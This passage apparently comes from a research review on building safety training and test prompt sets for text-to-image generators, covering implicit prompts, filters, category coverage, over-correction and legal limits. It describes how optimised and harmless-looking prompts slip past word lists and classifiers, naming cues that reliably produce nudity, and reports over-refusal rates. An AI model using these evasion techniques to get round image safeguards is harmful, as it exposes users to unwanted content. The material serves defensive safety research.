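Generating more images per prompt helps, but the selection still favours prompts that often produce harmful images. If a prompt is kept when at least one of its four images is harmful, a prompt with a 50% chance of harm per image is kept 94% of the time, and one with a 10% chance is kept 34% of the time.

Which prompts get discarded also depends on the generator. Among the prompts that Zhang and colleagues kept, 92% of those about illegal trade produced a harmful image on Stable Diffusion 3, but only 53% did on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If they had selected prompts with the older model, they might have lost nearly half of the illegal-trade prompts. PixArt, which seems to suppress nudity, produced harmful images for only 21% of the explicitly pornographic prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Developers should therefore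 test prompts on the same model that will generate the rejected images.

When developers use a classifier to select prompts, they can lose prompts whose harmful images the classifier misses. In tests for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the Q16 classifier correctly classified 89% of the bloody images but only 21% of those showing illegal trade. A developer who relied on Q16 alone would discard most of the illegal-trade prompts, even though their images were harmful. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people check the images.

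A developer can keep generating images from a low-yield prompt until one is harmful. If each image has a 10% chance of being harmful, this takes ten attempts on average, and the harmless attempts can supply the safe image for the pair. The extra computing may be worthwhile if the prompt resembles something people often type. A request that produces a harmful image one time in twenty will produce about 5,000 of them if users make it 100,000 times, far more than an extreme request that always produces one but is rarely made.

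## How many unsafe prompts look harmless, and why does it matter?

A prompt that only sometimes produces a harmful image is especially easy to overlook when its wording seems harmless. Implicit prompts like this get past filters that check only the text, and the people who type them may not want a harmful image. To count them, researchers must judge whether each prompt looks harmless and whether its images are harmful. Published figures vary enormously, mostly because researchers judge the wording differently.

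### Toxic language and banned words

Two studies have tested the wording of I2P, the set of prompts found by searching for harmful-looking pictures. Schramowski and colleagues used Perspective, which rated only 1.5% of the 4,703 prompts toxic, or about 70. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, compared the same prompts with a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The list would have blocked 34% of them, or about 1,600.

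Both figures can be right because the tests detect different things. Perspective scores abusive language, and a calm request for an oil painting of a bleeding soldier contains none. A word list matches words regardless of tone or context. Midjourney's list included "blood", so it would block both a gory scene and a landscape under a blood moon. The list also concentrated on sexual terms, and the share of I2P's sexual prompts it blocked was almost four times the share of hate prompts.

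Perspective passed 98.5% of the prompts and the word list passed 66%, but neither figure is the share of implicit prompts. Both include prompts that openly describe violence in polite or unlisted words, as well as prompts that usually produce harmless images. The word list also wrongly excludes prompts that use a banned word innocently but still lead to a harmful picture.

### The 1,100 prompts that passed the filter

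To find prompts suitable for the Adversarial Nibbler competition, Brack and colleagues selected those in I2P that contained no banned word and had, according to I2P's published data, at least a 50% chance of producing an inappropriate image on Stable Diffusion. About 1,100 prompts, or 23% of I2P, met both conditions. Roughly 2,000 others also contained no banned word but produced inappropriate images less than half the time.

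Many of the 1,100 prompts are not really implicit. Some passed only because the user had misspelled a banned word. Others could pass because the list of banned words contained "nude" but not "nudity", and "blood" but not "bleeding", and left out "murder", "robbery" and "violent" altogether. A prompt that describes a murder is explicit even if it contains no banned word. Brack and colleagues do not report how many of the prompts name the harm explicitly.

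In other cases, the harm is doubtful. More than 100 of the prompts are about public figures, including 80 about Donald Trump. Most of the resulting pictures would be acceptable if they showed a stranger, but they place a real person in a situation that could damage their reputation, such as prison. Many other prompts produce disturbing pictures that are inappropriate by I2P's definition but probably not harmful by Adversarial Nibbler's narrower one.

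The set contains clear examples of implicit prompts. Certain complimentary adjectives, combined with ordinary words for the body, reliably produced pictures of nude women. Some artists' names had a similar effect because those artists often depict nudity. A longer list of banned words would not solve this problem, since banning the adjectives would also block many innocent portraits.

The 50% threshold excludes some implicit prompts too. If a prompt for an alley after closing time produces a fight in three pictures out of ten, it is implicit but would not be among the 1,100. The 23% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

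### The same prompts, judged by people and by classifiers

*Adversarial Nibbler* offers a more direct comparison, because people and classifiers judged the same prompts and pictures. In the human ratings, a prompt or picture counted as safe if at least three of the five raters said so. The organisers also ran five text classifiers and seven image classifiers, and counted a prompt or picture as unsafe if any one of them flagged it. The shares below come from the published counts, which cover about 1,500 prompt-picture pairs.

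| Judge | Prompts rated safe | Pairs with a safe prompt and an unsafe picture | Unsafe pictures that came from safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 31% | 44% |
| Classifiers | 76% | 53% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the unsafe pictures came from implicit prompts according to the raters, but more than four in five did according to the classifiers.

The gap comes mainly from the third of prompts that the classifiers called safe and the raters called unsafe. The classifiers were particularly likely to miss coded language and harmless objects that resemble something forbidden, such as red paint standing in for blood. People often recognise what these prompts imply. The raters judged the picture unsafe 87% of the time when only they called the prompt unsafe, and 64% of the time when both they and the classifiers called it safe.

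This suggests that the raters were noticing something real in the text, although they saw each picture before judging its prompt. They were also less accurate on text. On test items with known answers, they judged 92% of the pictures correctly but only 82% of the prompts. Comparing implicit shares between datasets therefore requires the same judge for all of them, ideally one who has not seen the pictures.

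### How the sources differ by design

In the machine-written sets, the share of implicit prompts depends largely on the instructions given to the language model. The instructions for CoPro and CoProV2 both required the exact concept word in every unsafe caption, so most of their prompts should be explicit. There are exceptions because some concepts are everyday words. For example, CoProV2 includes the concept "knife", and a caption can mention a knife without describing any harm.

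CoPro's synonym version relaxes the requirement by replacing each concept word with a synonym. Liu and colleagues' *Latent Guard* used it to test a simple filter that blocks any prompt containing one of CoPro's 578 training concepts. The test combined unsafe and safe captions, and guessing would score about 0.5. The filter's accuracy was 0.805 when the unsafe captions contained the original concept words, but only 0.549 when they contained synonyms. Even the first score is not very high, probably because the filter also blocks safe captions that contain a concept word inside another word, such as "gun" in "begun".

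The synonym captions still look unsafe to a reader. The instructions asked for synonyms as severe as the original words, and a language model that classified the captions by reading them was about equally accurate on both versions (0.747 on the original words and 0.764 on the synonyms). The synonym set therefore tests whether a filter depends on exact words, but provides little evidence about implicit prompts.

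Replacing the word with a synonym made little difference to the images either. The IP was 0.232 for the original captions and 0.223 for the synonym versions, so the images depended on the scene described and not just on a particular word.

Prompts typed by users are harder to recognise as unsafe from their text. When Liu and colleagues combined I2P with harmless photo captions, the language model's accuracy fell to 0.650. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, because the test counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, including those that usually produce harmless pictures.

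Of these sources, only Adversarial Nibbler asked people for implicit prompts, but raters judged that fewer than a third of its pairs qualified.

### Does training on explicit prompts protect against implicit ones?

Explicit training prompts might be enough if a model learned from them to avoid harmful pictures in general. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after *AlignGuard*'s training on CoProV2, using CoProV2's test captions and versions of them rewritten by four prompt optimisers.

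| Test prompts | IP before training | IP after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2, original captions | 0.51 | 0.07 | 86% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.12 | 82% |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.09 | 84% |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.07 | 85% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.43 | 0.08 | 81% |
| I2P | 0.36 | 0.11 | 69% |

Training on mostly explicit prompts protected the model almost as well against the optimised prompts as against the original captions. It also worked better than ESD-u, a concept-erasure method, which left IPs of 0.21 to 0.43 on the four optimised sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the protection holds even when the harmful concept is not explicit in the prompt.

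That is good evidence about disguised requests, but an optimised prompt differs from an ordinary implicit prompt because the optimiser starts with a harmful request and searches for different text that has the same effect on the model. MMA-Diffusion, for example, searches for text that the generator's text encoder represents in nearly the same way as the original, and P4D for text that leads to similar noise predictions. If the model processes the disguised request much like the explicit one, training against the explicit one should help with both.

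When a model draws a fight in response to a prompt for an alley after closing time, the fight comes from associations in its training images, not from a hidden request in the prompt. The prompt's embedding may be far from that of a prompt about fighting, so safety training on explicit prompts about fights might not change what the model draws for the alley.

Optimised text may not look harmless. In Liu and colleagues' earlier tests on CoPro, the language model was more accurate on captions with an optimised string in place of the concept (0.867) than on captions that named the concept (0.747). This is probably because a string of unrelated word fragments looks suspicious, unlike the alley prompt, which looks like any other request for a painting.

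The I2P result is more relevant to ordinary users, because people wrote those prompts for their own purposes. The fall from 0.36 to 0.11 is substantial but proportionally smaller than the falls on CoProV2 and the optimised sets. Part of the difference may come from false alarms, since even ordinary photo captions have an IP of 0.06. I2P also mixes explicit and implicit prompts, and Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

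A better test would use the 1,100 prompts that passed Midjourney's word list, minus those that name the harm. The nearest existing evidence comes from AdvPIE, Ma and colleagues' automated search for harmless-looking prompts. It had a 30% success rate against the *AlignGuard* version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, although people confirmed only a minority of its successes on other generators. Explicit training data seems to provide considerable protection, but probably less against naturally worded implicit prompts than the results on optimised text suggest.

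### The risk of altering innocent requests

A developer could respond by adding implicit prompts to the training set, but these are harder to train on than explicit ones. With an explicit prompt, the model can learn to react to the words that indicate the harm. The alley prompt contains only words that also appear in innocent requests, so anything the model learns from it could affect other pictures of alleys, paintings or night scenes.

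The risk is smaller if the safe image fits the prompt, as an empty alley at night would. If the image instead shows friends embracing on a sunny street, the model also learns to ignore the time of day and mood the user asked for.

The standard way to get a safe image is to have a language model rewrite the unsafe prompt to remove the harm. With an implicit prompt, this is likely to produce a mismatched image, because the prompt has no stated harm to remove and the language model can only change something innocent. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite these prompts so that image generators would accept them, with instructions to preserve the meaning. A manual check found that only 66% of the rewrites about sexual subjects and 44% of those about illegal activities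 did so.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often five image-generation systems refused such prompts. Average refusal rates ranged from 2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 52% for the web version of DALL·E 3. Systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Those refusals came mainly from filters, and users can see when a filter has blocked a request. A model trained on safety preference pairs still generates an image, but it may not be the one the user requested. A refusal rate would not measure this kind of over-correction.

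IP would not detect it either. Liu and colleagues used an erasure method called UCE to remove all 723 of CoProV2's concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The IP on CoProV2 fell to 0.02, lower than *AlignGuard*'s 0.07. But the CLIPScore, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, fell from 33.5 to 3.1. The model produced few unsafe images because its pictures no longer matched the prompts.

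### Measuring over-correction

CLIPScore can also miss less severe damage. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested eight safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a more detailed benchmark called TIFA. It has about 4,000 harmless prompts and more than 25,000 questions about what the pictures should contain, such as how many dogs there are or what colour a vase is. A vision-language model answers the questions from each picture.

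The base model scored 76.3, and the safety methods scored between 60.1 and 74.8, a relative loss of 2% to 21%. One method, DES, trains the text encoder to move sexual prompts away from their original meaning. Its CLIPScore fell only slightly, from 26.5 to 25.5, and its score on FID, a standard measure of image realism, improved. But its accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1% to 71.1%, though the training was meant to suppress sexual content.

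Yousaf and colleagues looked for the cause in the text embeddings. They measured how widely the embeddings $z_i$ of $B$ harmless prompts were spread around their average $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2$$

After DES training, the spread of prompt embeddings was 80% of its original value overall and 68% for prompts about food. When prompts have more similar embeddings, the generator has less information to tell them apart. Across TIFA's question categories, accuracy tended to fall more where the spread was smaller (a correlation of −0.86).

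This correlation does not prove that the shrinking spread caused the errors, but Yousaf and colleagues also tried adding terms to DES's loss that preserved the spread and kept similar prompts close together. This avoided much of the damage, raising the TIFA score from 71.6 to 75.4, while the average success rate of attacks and other sexual test prompts rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

These results do not show that implicit training prompts are especially risky. Safe-CLIP lost the most, and its training captions had harmful content deliberately written into them. A method that suppresses harm during image generation, without any training, lost 3%. None of these eight methods uses safety preference pairs. Yousaf and colleagues list *AlignGuard* among the methods whose developers used FID and CLIPScore to check performance on harmless prompts. Its CLIPScore fell from 33.5 to 32.3, but that score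 alone cannot show how well the model still handles details such as colours and object counts.

Some safety training improves performance on harmless prompts. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains a model with a safety reward on prompts that focus on nudity. The model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and arrangements, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. The model also produced images of hate, violence and illegal activity less often, although the training did not target them.

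Harmless examples in the training data can limit over-correction. When Liu and colleagues left out the part of *AlignGuard*'s training that uses safe prompts, the CLIPScore was 30.8 instead of 32.3, and the IP on CoProV2 was 0.16 instead of 0.07. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) keeps the base model frozen and trains a separate module to correct its noise predictions. The module's training data include ordinary captioned photographs from Flickr30k, which teach it to make no correction when a request is harmless.

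Captions of everyday photographs may not be enough for a model trained on implicit prompts. The requests most at risk closely resemble the training prompts, such as other paintings of alleys at night or portraits that use the same adjectives. A developer could train on some of these, paired with faithful, harmless pictures, and keep others aside to test whether the model still draws what they describe.

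## Which kinds of harm does each source cover or miss?

A model can learn to avoid a kind of harm only if its training set covers that harm or if training on other harms carries over. The harms a set covers depend mostly on choices developers make before they collect any prompts.

Searching a prompt log finds only the harms that the search terms describe. I2P, for example, has the seven categories its creators searched for. A language model writes prompts about the concepts it is given, such as the 723 used for CoPro and CoProV2. The harms found by red-teaming depend on the goals the organisers set and on what the participants can recognise. *From Seed to Harvest* points out that a small group of testers may miss a failure because nobody in the group has the cultural background to notice it.

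Searching more logs doesn't remove this dependence. For *T2ISafety* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues drew on several large public collections, including DiffusionDB, Pick-a-Pic and a set of prompts for video generators. They chose their categories first, filtered the prompts by keywords for each category, and had language models vote on where each prompt belonged. About 70,000 prompts remained. The filter would probably have dropped requests for any harm that had no keywords, even if users had made such requests often.

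*T2I-RiskyPrompt* took its prompts about pornography, violence and disturbing content from earlier datasets, which already had plenty. For copyright, it used GPT-4o's descriptions of pictures collected from the web. For illegal activities, GPT-4o listed objects associated with each crime and combined them at random. This fits what Ruan and colleagues suspected about SCP-10K, that user logs contain too few requests about illegal activity.

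### What four datasets count as harm

*T2ISafety*, by Li and colleagues, divides harm into three domains (toxicity, fairness and privacy), then into 12 tasks and 44 finer categories. The table compares the 12 tasks. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has six main categories and 14 subcategories, which appear in brackets below.

| Kind of harm | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | T2ISafety | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
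| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (explicit, borderline) |
| Violence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (weapons and conflicts, blood) |
| Shocking or disturbing images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (terrifying, other) |
| Hate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harassment or humiliation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illegal activity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (drugs, trade, theft, other) |
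| Politics or public figures | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (political figures, metaphors) |
| Intellectual property | No | No | Yes | Yes (logos, cartoon characters) |
| Identity documents | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bias by gender, age or race | No | No | Yes | No |

"No" means only that the dataset has no category for that harm at this level. A prompt for a picture of someone injuring themselves could still appear under violence, but a developer could not easily find such prompts or measure how well a model handles them.

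The number of categories in a source is a poor measure of which harms it covers. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* has twice as many categories as I2P, but none for hate, harassment or self-harm. It takes its categories from the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies. Such policies also protect the companies themselves, which helps explain why it has separate categories for logos and cartoon characters.

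Labelling rules affect the counts too. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* lets a prompt have several labels, whereas Li and colleagues' annotators had to choose the main harm in each image. A picture that was both violent and hateful would not count towards hate if the violence was more obvious.

### Some categories are much larger than others

A source can include a category of harm but have few prompts for it. In Adversarial Nibbler, the public competition, the sexual category is eight times the size of the hate category, so *From Seed to Harvest* took an equal number of prompts from each.

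The hate prompts also seem to use fewer kinds of trick. According to *From Seed to Harvest*, the original data included coded language and visual similarity for sexual and violent content, but not for hate or stereotypes. Participants may have found nudity easier to provoke and recognise than hate, partly because a hateful symbol can look like an ordinary pattern to anyone who doesn't know it.

I2P runs short of hate prompts because it used a single search term for hate, which could return at most 250 results. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) took 200 I2P prompts from each category for training and wanted another 100 from each for testing, but only 47 hate prompts were left. That implies a total of about 247, just under the limit.

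A test on 47 prompts is imprecise. If each prompt gives one image and a fifth of the images are unsafe, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 8 for 100 prompts. Hate also makes up only 7% of Han and Lee's 647 unsafe test prompts. If the share of unsafe images from hate prompts rose from 20% to 50%, the overall share would rise by about 2 points.

### DETONATE: a large set for hate

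One solution is to build a separate dataset for the neglected category. Kaippilly Mana, Borah and colleagues, in *DETONATE* (2026), did this for hate in three steps:

1. They took posts from two existing collections of English hate speech and used keywords, including slurs, to find those about race, gender or disability. This gave about 25,000 prompts, split evenly between the three subjects.
2. They used SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney to generate ten images for each prompt.
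3. A vision-language model and human annotators labelled the images for visible hate. They then paired a hateful image with a non-hateful one from the same prompt.

The result is about 100,000 pairs, or four per prompt, and roughly a hundred times as many hate prompts as in I2P. The two human annotators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.90) and with the model (0.86).

This method needs no safe rewrite, because both images come from the original prompt. However, the images may differ in much more than hateful content. The safe image may also be safe only because the generator failed to produce a coherent image. *DETONATE*'s prompts are social media posts, much like the 4chan sentences from which Leng and colleagues often got damaged images. An image of meaningless shapes contains no visible hate, so it could become the preferred image.

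Despite its size, the set also has no separate group for religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues counted images that are offensive on their own, but not those that are hateful only in context. Searching for slurs is a good way to find open abuse, but it misses the same contempt expressed in polite words or with a symbol.

Kaippilly Mana and colleagues report testing on 25,000 held-out prompts, about as many as the whole prompt set contains, so it is unclear how they separated the training and test prompts.

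### Training on one category helps with others

Uneven coverage would matter less if a model that learned to avoid one kind of harm also avoided others. To test this with *AlignGuard*, Liu and colleagues trained a separate "expert" for each of CoProV2's seven categories, then tested each expert on all seven. Each expert is a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA, that developers can add to the base model. The base model's average IP was 0.51.

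| Expert's training category | IP on that category, before | IP on that category, after | Average IP on all seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Violence | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Self-harm | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sexual | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Illegal activity | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Every expert lowered the IP in every category, but only the hate and violence experts achieved the lowest IP in their own category. The hate expert reduced the IP on sexual prompts to 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the sexual expert, and the violence expert reduced it on self-harm prompts to 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the self-harm expert.

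Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the images have in common. Violence and self-harm both often involve blood, and some of the hate prompts may contain sexual slurs. They conclude that their method is robust to the choice of concepts.

Covering all seven categories still helped. Liu and colleagues merged the experts into one set of weights. For each part of the model, they used the weights of the expert that most often had the strongest response there to a sample of 100 unsafe prompts. The merged version had an average IP of 0.07, half that of the hate expert. A single expert trained on all the categories at once did worse. Its published average is 0.16, but this looks like an error, because its seven category scores range from 0.16 to 0.22 and average about 0.20.

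Given these results, some imbalance between related categories is acceptable. A developer with many violent prompts and few about self-harm can expect the violent ones to help with both categories. Putting a prompt in the wrong one of the seven categories probably also does little damage.

The results are much weaker evidence about harms outside the seven categories. One language model wrote both the training and the test prompts, so any expert might have learned to react to that model's style. The safe captions may also be too cheerful, so an expert might have learned to replace unpleasant scenes with pleasant ones. Either would lower the IP everywhere, even if the expert learned little about particular harms. Testing the separate experts on I2P would have helped to show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues report I2P results only for the merged version.

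The classifiers are also limited, because Q16 and NudeNet respond mainly to disturbing scenes and exposed bodies. A convincing fake passport contains neither, so a model might get an excellent IP score after training and still be just as likely to generate one as before.

With other methods, progress on one harm can leave another almost unchanged. Li and colleagues tested ESD, a concept-erasure method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its default settings. The share of safe images rose from 39% to 73% for sexual prompts, but only from 43% to 46% for violent ones. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because ESD doesn't train on preference pairs.

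Safety training on other kinds of harm seems least likely to carry over to copyright, because two cartoon characters may have nothing in common except that somebody owns them. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tried *AlignGuard*'s method on copyright and on political content, and in both cases training collapsed and left an unusable model. This was a reproduction of another team's method, so better settings might have worked. Even so, a developer should not assume that training on violence and nudity will also cover logos or politicians.

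### Stereotypes

A stereotype may be invisible in any one picture. *From Seed to Harvest* gives the example of the prompt "Friday prayers", for which an image generator showed only Muslims. One picture of Muslims at prayer is harmless, and the problem appears only when every picture shows the same religious group.

Li and colleagues therefore measure bias over many images. They wrote 236 neutral prompts about people by hand, and a model then classified the gender, age and race of the people in the pictures. If a share $p_i$ of the pictures shows group $i$, and there are $n$ groups, the score is

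$$D = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

This score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and equal shares, divided by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means every group appears equally often, and 1 means only one group appears. For gender, a set of pictures with 90% men would score 0.53.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.002 for gender, equivalent to a split of about 53 to 47, but 0.286 for race. PixArt-α scored 0.833 for race, so nearly all the people in its images must have been from one group. The score assumes equal shares are ideal, includes only two genders and five racial groups, and relies on a model to judge both from appearance.

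Safety preference pairs are poorly suited to correcting bias, because neither image in a pair would be unsafe on its own. Suppose a model draws a man whenever someone asks for an engineer. A developer could train it on pairs in which a picture of a woman is preferred to a picture of a man, but with enough of these pairs the model might start drawing only women. Training has to stop at the right balance, and a single pair doesn't show where that is.

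### Privacy and real people

I2P contains prompts about public figures but has no category for them. *T2ISafety* has 646 test prompts about public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. In Li and colleagues' main comparison of 15 generators, the average share of safe images on these tasks ranged from 34% for a version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74% for Show-o, a model that both interprets and generates images.

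Li and colleagues had to train their own classifier, ImageGuard, to get these figures. On their privacy test images, it had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.36 for GPT-4o. ImageGuard had an advantage because it was trained on similar data, and newer commercial models may do better than these two from 2024. But a developer who selects training prompts with Q16 and NudeNet would discard most privacy prompts as harmless.

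Private individuals are harder for any source of prompts to cover. A base model has usually seen many pictures of a president and few or none of a particular schoolteacher, so typing the teacher's name would produce a picture of a stranger. Someone who wants to abuse a private person's likeness would normally give the model photographs of them, and a dataset of text prompts doesn't include such photographs.

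### Writing inside images

None of the four datasets has a main category for harmful writing inside images, and CoPro deliberately excluded it. A slur on a wall, for example, can make an ordinary street scene hateful. Leaving out such writing was reasonable for early generators, which rarely produced correctly spelled text.

Newer image models are better at rendering text. In tests for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 74% of the prompts about logos succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 98% on Stable Diffusion 3. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* attributes the difference partly to better text rendering. This would also help a model produce threatening signs or fake notices, so a prompt set that left out written text misses more potential harm now than it did in 2024.

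### Languages and cultures

Nearly all the prompts in DiffusionDB, which supplies several later datasets, are in English, and *DETONATE* used only English hate speech. Datasets like these can't show whether a model trained on English prompts also refuses the same harmful requests in Hindi or Arabic.

Translation would help with explicit prompts, but less with coded language. An innocent word in one language can be slang for a drug in another, and a literal translation would lose the second meaning. A gesture or an animal that is harmless in one country may also be a serious insult elsewhere, and an English list of concepts is unlikely to include it.

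Language models don't necessarily fill these gaps. The expanded set in *From Seed to Harvest* names many more places and peoples than the human-written originals, but the paper warns that the models were trained mainly on English text and may rely on stereotypes. Moving a scene from London to Lagos doesn't ensure that the prompt covers what people in Lagos would find offensive. Recruiting red-teamers from more countries would address this more directly but would cost much more per prompt.

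### Harms that depend on the viewer

Even people from the same culture disagree about what is harmful. Lei and colleagues mention a medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy and a parent who wants stricter limits for a child. A standard preference pair can't satisfy both, because it labels the same image as unsafe for everyone.

The Sage dataset makes the label depend on the user. It includes 1,000 invented users of different ages, genders, religions and states of health, and GPT-4.1-mini inferred which kinds of content each would want to ban or allow. If a user bans violence, the safe picture is the preferred one for a violent prompt. If the user allows it, the violent picture is preferred, and the model learns to draw violence for that user.

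Lei and colleagues used seven of Sage's ten categories for personalised training. They left out illegal activity, intellectual property and political content because they believe the limits on those should be the same for everyone. A dataset can therefore cover a harm that is left out of a model's training.

People may disagree about which harms are a matter of taste. Sage includes self-harm, so some of its pairs teach the model to prefer a picture of self-harm for users who supposedly accept it. A language model also guessed these preferences from traits such as religion and mental health, which could build stereotypes about people with those traits into the training. Asking real people would be slower, but it would show how often the guesses are right.

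### Images that developers may not make

No source of prompts can solve the problem of covering child sexual abuse material in safety training, because a developer would have to generate the rejected image to build a preference pair. In many countries that is a crime, even when the image is entirely artificial.

In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal whether or not AI made them, as the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms. The Act adds an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised to make them, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026, the Act's official text still labelled the section creating this offence in England and Wales "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

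These laws also prevented developers from identifying when safeguards failed or verifying that a fix worked, according to a UK Parliament document on an amendment to the bill. The amendment lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a legal defence. Ministers will be able to authorise AI developers as testers, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, according to the government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

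The testing power also covers some images of adults. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) lists extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images alongside child abuse material. Developers who generate rejected images of real people in sexual scenes may therefore face legal problems too.

The factsheet describes a power for ministers to authorise testers, which doesn't give every developer permission to test. It names no organisation that ministers have authorised. It is also unclear whether a testing defence would cover safety training. A tester needs to find out whether a model can produce an illegal image, whereas a developer using preference pairs would have to make thousands of such images, store them, and train on them repeatedly.

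US developers appear to have less protection. The legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press, in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that companies face legal risk if they red-team their models for this material. Arkansas state law exempts adversarial testing, but the exemption doesn't protect anyone from stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that would let companies test without fear of prosecution. This is an expert's assessment, not an official statement of the law.

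A bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim addresses child sexual abuse images already in AI training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, the Washington Examiner reported in *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*. The bill appears to be the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which congress.wiki summarises as a voluntary framework for finding and removing such images, with limited immunity from civil claims. The summary lists no progress since July 2025. Protection from civil claims would not stop a prosecutor from charging a developer who generated new images.

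Without such images, developers can still remove abuse material from the original training data and block requests with a text filter such as *Latent Guard*. Neither fully works, because a model may still produce abuse material by combining things it learned from lawful images, and anyone with a copy of an open model can remove the filter. Training against adult sexual content might also carry over to abuse material, as training did between *AlignGuard*'s categories. But testing this directly could produce illegal images if the safeguards failed, so developers would need legal authorisation.

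## How closely do the prompts resemble real requests?

A prompt set can cover a harm but describe it in words no user would type. Researchers often call their prompts "real-world", which can refer to authorship (users typed the prompts into an image generator), wording (the prompts read like requests people make now, whoever wrote them) or frequency (the set contains each kind of request about as often as users make it).

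These properties don't always occur together. A language model could imitate current wording perfectly, but none of its prompts would come from a real user. The 4chan sentences in Unsafe Diffusion come from real people, but they were writing to each other, not to an image generator.

### What keyword search does to frequency

Stable Diffusion users typed the prompts in I2P, but the dataset doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Schramowski and colleagues kept at most 250 results per search term, however many matching images Discord users had made, and a repeated prompt counts only once. The balance between harms in I2P therefore reflects the choice of search terms more than what people wanted.

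This limits what an IP measured on I2P can show. Suppose prompt $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of all requests and produces a harmful image with probability $u_i$. The rate that users actually experience is

$$R = \sum_i q_i u_i$$

whereas the IP of a set of $n$ prompts gives each prompt the same weight, $1/n$. Take just two prompts. People type the first 99 times and get a harmful image 1% of the time, and they type the other once and get a harmful image 90% of the time. The IP of this pair is 45.5%, but only 1.9% of the images that users receive are harmful.

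A random sample of DiffusionDB would come closer to real frequencies if it kept repeated requests, though only for one moderated server in 2022.

A test meant to predict how often users will see harmful images needs to include each kind of request in the same proportion as users make it. Training data doesn't, since a developer may want many examples of a rare but severe harm.

### Length and style

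In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the average length of four prompt sets in tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three people label each image for nudity, violence and horror.

| Prompts | Origin | Average length | Images labelled unsafe |
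|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Stable Diffusion users | 20 tokens | 41% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, Lexica | Stable Diffusion users | 17 tokens | 54% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, 4chan | Message board posts | 8 tokens | 23% |
| Unsafe Diffusion, template | Researchers | 17 tokens | 76% |

The template prompts, which no user typed, produced unsafe images most often. The 4chan sentences did so least often, although every one of them scored as highly toxic. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these sentences express opinions or lack descriptive detail. The Lexica and template prompts are equally long on average, but their rates of unsafe images differ by more than 20 percentage points, so length alone does not explain the results.

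CoProV2's captions are supposed to be one grammatical sentence of at most 15 words. Liu and colleagues print seven of the prompts behind their sample images in full, and these average 11 words, although one has 17. Fifteen words usually come to slightly more than 15 tokens, so a caption at the limit is not much shorter than an average I2P prompt.

The larger difference is in form. These invented examples all concern a harmless picture of an alley or a person in the rain:

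| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Style tags | alley at night, wet cobblestones, oil painting, moody lighting, highly detailed, sharp focus, 8k |
| Caption | A man walks down a wet alley after the bars close. |
| Conversational request | Could you paint the alley behind a bar just after closing time? I'd like it to feel lonely, with one lamp still lit. |
| Edit of an uploaded photograph | put him in a raincoat |

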